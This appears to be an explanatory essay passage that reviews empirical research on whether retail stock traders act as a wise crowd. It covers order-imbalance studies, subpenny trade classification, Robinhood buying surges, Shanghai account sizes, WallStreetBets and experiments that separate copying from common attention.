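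In the paper's internet appendix, Barber and colleagues weighted every stock equally and found that the most heavily bought fifth beat the most heavily sold fifth by about 8 basis points the next day. When they instead weighted stocks by the money that investors had put in or taken out, the stocks bought trailed the stocks sold by about 9 basis points on the day of the trade and had no reliable advantage afterwards.

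Whether this crowd is wise therefore depends on the question. The investors' orders contain information about a typical small company, which is useful to anyone who can see all the orders, but they are a poor guide to how the investors' own savings will do.

Account-level data can show what different retail investors contribute. In *Retail Trading and Return Predictability in China*, Jones, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided Chinese retail investors into five groups. The working paper *Understanding Retail Investors* found that the larger investors tended to trade against the day's price moves, supplying liquidity, and may also have been trading on information over longer periods.

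### Did the investors copy one another?

We can't tell from Kelley and Tetlock's study whether the orders show a wise crowd, because it records what investors ordered but not what they had read, whom they had talked to or whose trades they had seen. An imbalance of 0.4 could come from many people who reached their own conclusions, from one well-informed person and many followers, or from people who never spoke but read the same article. All of them could also see the price, which already reflected what others had done.

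Successful prediction isn't evidence that the investors decided independently, either. In the village of farmers, almost everyone ended up copying, yet the majority usually chose the better seed. A researcher who saw only the farmers' seed orders would find that the orders predicted the harvest. Da and Huang randomly hid social information from some users on Estimize, but nobody did this with these retail investors.

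The study also doesn't measure whether the crowd was more accurate than its members, which is the usual test of crowd wisdom. It comes closest when it compares the customers of single brokers with those of all the brokers together. A one-unit rise in market-order imbalance predicted an extra 4.3 basis points of return over the next week for the median broker's customers, compared with 20.7 for all the brokers together. Kelley and Tetlock attribute at least some of this difference to random noise in each broker's orders, which pooling would reduce. But they used different rules for including shares in the two analyses, and each broker's customers are a crowd rather than a single investor.

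Copying matters here because it can stop uninformed trades from cancelling out. Suppose the 1,000 coin tossers in the earlier example form 20 groups of 50, and everyone in a group copies one member's toss. The coin tossers lose no more on average than before, and the 100 informed people know just as much. But the crowd's imbalance now points in the right direction only 59 per cent of the time. It points in the wrong direction 25 per cent of the time, and purchases and sales are exactly equal the remaining 16 per cent of the time.

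## Has the case for wise retail investors held up, and when do they herd?

Kelley and Tetlock's 2013 study used private data that ended in 2007. *Tracking Retail Investor Activity* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in public records of American trades from 2010 to 2015. But the pattern faded after 2016, and later studies of sudden rushes into particular shares found that the buyers usually did badly.

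### Finding retail trades in public records

Public records show the price of every trade in American shares but not who made it. Boehmer and colleagues used fractions of a cent in trade prices to identify likely retail trades. Brokers send most retail market orders to firms that fill them off the exchanges, usually at a price slightly better than the best public quote. Institutions seldom get these small price improvements.

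If the best public quotes for a share are $10.00 for sellers and $10.01 for buyers, a retail buyer might pay $10.009 and a retail seller might receive $10.001. Boehmer and colleagues therefore counted an off-exchange trade as a retail purchase if its price was just below a whole cent and as a retail sale if it was just above. They ignored trades at whole cents or near half cents, where institutions often trade. The rule covers only market orders, because limit orders have to be in whole cents. The trades they identified made up about 7 per cent of all shares traded.

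They then checked whether each week's order imbalances predicted the next week's returns for about 3,000 companies. A share at the 75th percentile of retail buying earned about 11 basis points more than one at the 25th. The gap was 22 basis points among the smallest third of companies and less than 3 among the largest. The effect weakened over six to eight weeks and did not reverse within twelve.

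Somewhat less than half of it came from the tendency of retail buying to continue from one week to the next, which can keep pushing a price up. Neither investors' habit of buying after price falls nor the tone of that week's news explained the rest. Boehmer and colleagues think some of it may reflect real knowledge about companies, but they call the evidence "suggestive, but only suggestive". They are right to be cautious, because the unexplained part would also include anything their rough measures of the other explanations missed. Unlike the market orders in Kelley and Tetlock's data, these orders didn't reliably predict the tone of later news.

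Retail investors showed no ability to time the market. Their total buying across all companies didn't predict whether the market would rise, and their orders for six large funds that track American shares didn't predict those funds' returns. One possible reason is that investors sometimes become optimistic together and buy nearly everything. This shared error cancels out when researchers compare shares in the same week, but not when they test whether people bought at the right time.

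### How often does the method misread a trade?

Boehmer and colleagues tested their rule on Nasdaq records for 117 companies in October 2010. Among trades in shares priced below $100, it correctly distinguished purchases from sales 98 per cent of the time. The rule did much worse when Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, tested it on 85,000 trades they had placed through six retail brokerage accounts. It identified only 35 per cent of the trades as retail, and misclassified the direction (buy or sell) of 28 per cent of those.

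The rule is likely to mistake purchases for sales, or the reverse, when the public quotes are far apart. Suppose they are $10.00 and $10.10, and a retail buyer pays $10.091. This is just above a whole cent, so the rule counts the purchase as a sale. A better method compares the price with the midpoint of the quotes, here $10.05, and counts anything well above it as a purchase. This reduced errors in direction from 28 to 5 per cent.

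The two tests don't necessarily conflict. The Nasdaq sample consisted mostly of larger companies, whose quotes tend to be closer together, and the test trades came eleven years later.

If errors in labelling trades as buys or sells are random, they shrink the measured imbalance. With 700 shares bought and 300 sold, an error rate of 28 per cent would reduce it from 0.4 to about 0.18. Such errors usually hide a real relationship and seldom create a false one, so they can't easily explain why the imbalances predicted returns.

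It would be more serious if many of the trades weren't retail, because some of the crowd's apparent knowledge might then belong to professionals. According to Ardia and colleagues, *Identifying Market Maker Trades as “Retail” from TAQ*, by Battalio, Jennings and colleagues, found that the rule caught fewer than a third of known retail trades and could often include institutional ones. Kelley compared the rule's imbalances for 2007 with those in the private data, where codes identify retail orders, and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.51. The private data cover only part of retail trading, so we wouldn't expect a perfect match, but correlations this low leave a lot of room for error.

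Ardia and colleagues repeated the analysis with both ways of telling purchases from sales. For 2010–2015, most of the original conclusions also held with the midpoint method, so mistaking purchases for sales, or the reverse, hadn't produced them. For 2016–2021, retail orders classified by the original method no longer predicted the returns of large companies. For other companies, the prediction mostly lasted about four weeks. Buying the fifth of shares with the highest imbalances and selling the fifth with the lowest was no longer profitable across the whole market.

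The midpoint method also showed a decline, but a smaller one. The correlation between the two methods' imbalances had fallen from 0.68 to 0.44, so part of the apparent decline may come from the original method getting worse. The rest could mean that retail investors became less well informed, or that professionals began using the same public records and left less to gain, but we can't tell which from the reanalysis.

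### Retail investors who bet on a fall

The strongest evidence of skill concerns the small group of retail investors who sell borrowed shares. Kelley and Tetlock examined nearly seven million of these short sales, worth $144 billion, using the same private data as their earlier study. Each day they ranked shares by how heavily retail investors had shorted them over the past week. About half had no retail short sales, and they divided the rest into four equal groups.

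They then calculated the return from shorting the most heavily shorted group and buying the shares that nobody had shorted. Over trading days 2 to 20, this strategy earned 0.68 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year, after adjusting for exposure to the market, company size and book-to-market ratio. The prices of the heavily shorted shares showed no sign of recovering within a year. They would have recovered if pessimism had merely pushed them too low.

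The retail short sellers weren't simply copying professionals. Their short selling had a correlation of only 0.12 with that of institutions, and it still predicted returns after the researchers controlled for what institutions were doing. It predicted returns best for small companies, while institutions' short selling was about equally informative for small and large ones.

Two earlier studies had found no such skill, but both had little data on retail short selling. One used the New York Stock Exchange, where fewer than 2 per cent of short-sale orders came from retail investors. The other used a single broker's customers, who made fewer than two short sales per company per year.

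The 9 per cent is what a portfolio based on these orders would have earned before costs. Retail short sellers may have kept much less, because they pay relatively high fees to borrow shares. The result also comes from the same years and the same two firms as the original study, so it helps explain that study's findings but doesn't independently confirm them.

### Large and small accounts in Shanghai

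Data from China show much more directly that one retail crowd can contain groups with very different results. *Understanding Retail Investors*, the working paper behind the 2025 study by Jones, Shi and colleagues, covers about 53 million retail accounts on the Shanghai Stock Exchange from January 2016 to June 2019. The table shows whether each group's trades correctly predicted the direction of the next day's returns.

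| Account size (yuan) | Share of retail accounts | Share of all trading | Direction of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 58.7% | 5% | Wrong |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 28.6% | 17% | Wrong |
| 500,000 to 3 million | 10.9% | 27% | Wrong |
| 3 million to 10 million | 1.4% | 13% | Wrong |
| Over 10 million | 0.4% | 19% | Right |

These patterns lasted for at least twelve weeks. According to *Understanding Retail Investors*, smaller investors tended to buy after a one-day price rise, showed signs of overconfidence and a taste for gambling, and failed to anticipate earnings news. The largest investors did anticipate it and traded against the smaller investors' mistakes.

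A similar split could help explain the American results, but the two markets are very different. Retail investors do about 81 per cent of the trading in Shanghai, so they mostly trade with one another and can't all be on the winning side. Also, few people would call someone with an account of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, a small investor.

### Gains that turn into losses

An earlier American study, *Do Retail Trades Move Markets?* (2009) by Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and Ning Zhu, found that stocks bought heavily by retail investors tended to do well the next week but poorly over the following year. The study used small trades as a stand-in for retail ones, which worked reasonably well until the early 2000s, when institutions began using computers to split large orders into small pieces.

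Shares that small traders bought heavily one week did well the next, as in the later studies. But when the researchers measured buying over a whole year, the heavily bought shares trailed the heavily sold ones by 4.4 percentage points the following year. They also found that small traders tended to buy the same shares, and to keep doing so.

This is what we would expect from noise traders, whose gains disappear once they stop buying. Kelley and Tetlock found no such reversal within a year of the orders they studied. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a day of heavy buying may often reflect news that somebody noticed early, while a year of one-sided buying is more likely to reflect a fashion. The earlier data also include the internet bubble, which Tetlock thinks drove many unskilled investors out of the market before his own data began.

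### What happened after a rush of buyers on Robinhood

Robinhood, an American brokerage app with commission-free trading, attracted many beginners. Until August 2020 it published how many of its users held each share, and the website Robintrack recorded the numbers about once an hour. *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses these records to study sudden surges of buyers. The figures below come from the paper's July 2021 draft.

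Each day, from the shares that had at least 100 users and were gaining more, they picked the 0.5 per cent with the largest percentage increase in users. This gave 4,884 surges between May 2018 and August 2020, or about nine a day. They call these "herding events", although the data don't show whether the buyers were copying one another. In an average surge, the share gained 1,100 users and its price rose by 14 per cent that day. Most of the price rise had already happened when the market opened.

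Over the next five trading days, the shares trailed the market by about 3.5 per cent on average. After 20 days they were 4.7 per cent behind, and almost two thirds had lost ground. Bigger surges preceded bigger losses. In the more than 20,000 cases where a share's users increased by at least 10 per cent, the average loss over the month was 1.8 per cent. In the 45 cases where users increased by at least 750 per cent, it was 19.6 per cent.

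Shares that have just jumped often fall back anyway, so the buying surges may not have caused all of the losses. After controlling for past returns, Barber and colleagues still found a loss of 2.6 to 2.9 per cent over five days. Losses also followed buying surges in shares that had dropped overnight, whose prices an ordinary rebound would have raised. The losses appeared only among companies worth less than $1 billion, whose prices are easier to move. These results suggest that buying temporarily held prices too high, though some of that buying probably came from similar investors using other brokers.

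### How the same crowd can do well overall

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, studied the same users over roughly the same period and reached a much more favourable conclusion. He built a portfolio to represent the whole crowd's holdings. Its returns from mid-2018 to mid-2020 were good, even after adjustment for risk. Users also bought more when the market crashed in March 2020 and profited when it recovered.

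The two findings are compatible because Welch measured what people held, while Barber and colleagues measured what happened after unusual bursts of buying. Most of the crowd's holdings were in large, heavily traded companies. On an average day, Robinhood users had just under 15 million positions, counting each stock a user held as one position. Nine surges a day, each adding 1,100 users, would create about 200,000 positions over 20 trading days, or 1.3 per cent of the total. If these positions lost 4.7 per cent in a month and all positions were the same size, the crowd's overall return would fall by only about 0.06 percentage points.

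People who already owned the share also benefited from the surge. Someone who gained the average 14 per cent on the day and then lost 4.7 per cent would still be nearly 9 per cent ahead. Those who bought late took the losses, and someone who regularly joined such surges could do very badly even while the crowd's portfolio did well.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how good that portfolio was. Barber and colleagues calculated that the crowd's overall risk-adjusted performance was not reliably different from zero. The evidence of good timing comes mainly from one crash followed by a quick recovery. Boehmer and colleagues found no sign of timing ability in six years of data on a much broader group, so the Robinhood users may have been lucky.

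### What the app put in front of people

Robinhood users' ten most popular purchases each day made up 35 per cent of their net buying, compared with 24 per cent among retail investors generally. Barber and colleagues wanted to know how much of this concentration was due to the app's design.

They focused on Robinhood's "Top Mover" list, which showed the 20 shares with the largest price changes that day. Most financial websites list winners and losers separately and tend to give winners more prominence, but Robinhood mixed them together. If the list influenced Robinhood users, they should have bought big losers almost as eagerly as big winners. They did, while retail investors in general bought far more of the winners.

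This could also mean that Robinhood attracted more people who like to buy after a fall. The list left out companies worth less than $300 million, which allows a better test. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below this limit whose prices had moved by similar amounts, and found that Robinhood users bought more of those above it. There was no such jump at $250 million, where the list had no cutoff. Since nothing else obvious changes at $300 million, this is good evidence that appearing on the list led people to buy.

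But the list showed price changes, not what other users had bought. Although a price change carries some information about other people's trades, a thousand people could each buy the share at the top of the list without copying anyone.

The app also had a "Most Popular" list, which showed what other users owned. Studying it would have tested copying more directly, but the list was long and hardly changed, so the researchers used the other list. We therefore know that the app influenced what people bought, but not whether seeing which shares were popular led them to copy others.

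Robinhood also didn't allow short selling. Users who thought a surge had gone too far could still bet against some shares by buying put options, which gain value when the price falls. Short selling elsewhere rose around these surges.

### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, people can see one another's reasons as well as their trades. Members post analyses, jokes and screenshots of their gains and losses, and others vote on them. The forum became famous in January 2021 for its part in the rise in the share price of GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops. The shares closed at about $17 on 4 January and $348 on 27 January, then fell to about $41 by 19 February. According to a staff report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the number of accounts trading them each day rose from under 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000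 on 27 January.

GameStop doesn't fit the simple cascade model, in which earlier choices are useful only as evidence about which option is better. Many professional investors had shorted the share. If the price rises, short sellers who want to limit their losses have to buy the share back, which pushes the price up further. Forum members hoped to force this by buying together. The more people joined, the more the earlier buyers stood to gain, so someone could sensibly follow the crowd while believing that the company was worth very little. But the regulator's staff concluded that short sellers made only a small part of the purchases and that other buyers' enthusiasm kept the price high.

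The GameStop episode seems to have worsened the forum's advice. In *Place Your Bets?* (2024), Daniel Bradley, Jan Hanousek, Russell Jame and Zicheng Xiao studied the forum's "due diligence" reports, in which members explain why they would buy or sell a share. Before the episode, the reports' recommendations predicted both returns and news about companies' earnings, but afterwards they no longer did.

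This is a reason not to treat the forum as inherently wise or foolish. Millions of people joined during the episode, and its success may have encouraged members to look for shares that others would rush to buy instead of shares that were cheap. A crowd's skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to the other. But the comparison is between two periods, and much else about the market changed at the same time.

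Semenova, Gorduza and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?*, found that activity on the forum had a "Granger causal" relationship with the returns of several assets. This means only that past activity improves a forecast of later returns, not that the activity causes those returns. Posts might persuade people to buy, but forum members might also notice news slightly before other investors do.

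### Copying or reading the same news?

Order records can look the same whether 1,000 buyers all read a company's announcement or ten read it and 990 follow them. But if those ten misunderstood it, nobody else is likely to notice.

A share that had a surge of buying on Robinhood was about 10 percentage points more likely to have another the next day. Early buyers could have attracted others, but news also often stays in the headlines for more than a day. Barber and colleagues also looked for surges among retail investors generally, and 73 per cent of these occurred in the same share and on the same day as a Robinhood surge. This suggests that much of the buying had a common cause outside the app, although some overlap was inevitable because the general data include Robinhood's users.

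To separate copying from common attention, researchers need something that changes what people know about each other's choices and leaves everything else alone.

| Study design | What differs between the groups | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order records | Nothing the researcher controls | People bought the same shares |
| A broker's outage | Whether one broker's customers can trade | Which shares those customers were trading |
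| The $300 million cutoff | Whether an app displays a share | Displaying a share makes people buy it |
| Random disclosure of others' choices | Whether someone learns what others chose | People copy |

A Robinhood outage shows how easily attention and copying can be confused. On 2 March 2020, the platform broke down for almost the whole trading day. The retail share of trades fell 6 per cent below its usual level across all companies, but 28 per cent below it for the 50 companies attracting the most attention. This is strong evidence that Robinhood users favoured attention-grabbing shares, but it does not show whether they had found them in the news, on the app or through each other.

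Researchers can answer the question by randomly varying whether people see others' choices. Da and Huang did this by hiding other people's forecasts from randomly chosen Estimize users. Leonardo Bursztyn, Florian Ederer, Bruno Ferman and Noam Yuchtman did it with actual investments in an experiment with a Brazilian brokerage, published in 2014. The brokerage offered a new investment to pairs of friends or relatives. If the first person wanted to buy it, a lottery decided whether they could. The brokerage then made the second person the same offer, randomly deciding whether to mention the first person's choice.

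Among people whose friend had wanted the investment, 42 per cent bought it when they heard nothing about the friend. The share was 71 per cent when they heard that the friend had wanted it but lost the lottery, and 93 per cent when they heard that the friend had bought it. The first increase shows that people treated a friend's choice as evidence that the investment was good. The second must have another cause, since the friend had made the same choice in both cases. People may have wanted to own what their friend owned, talk about it together, or avoid missing out on the same gains.

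The participants knew each other and were choosing an investment created for the experiment, so the percentages may not apply to strangers on an app. A brokerage could test this by showing its list of popular shares to a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves bought and earned.
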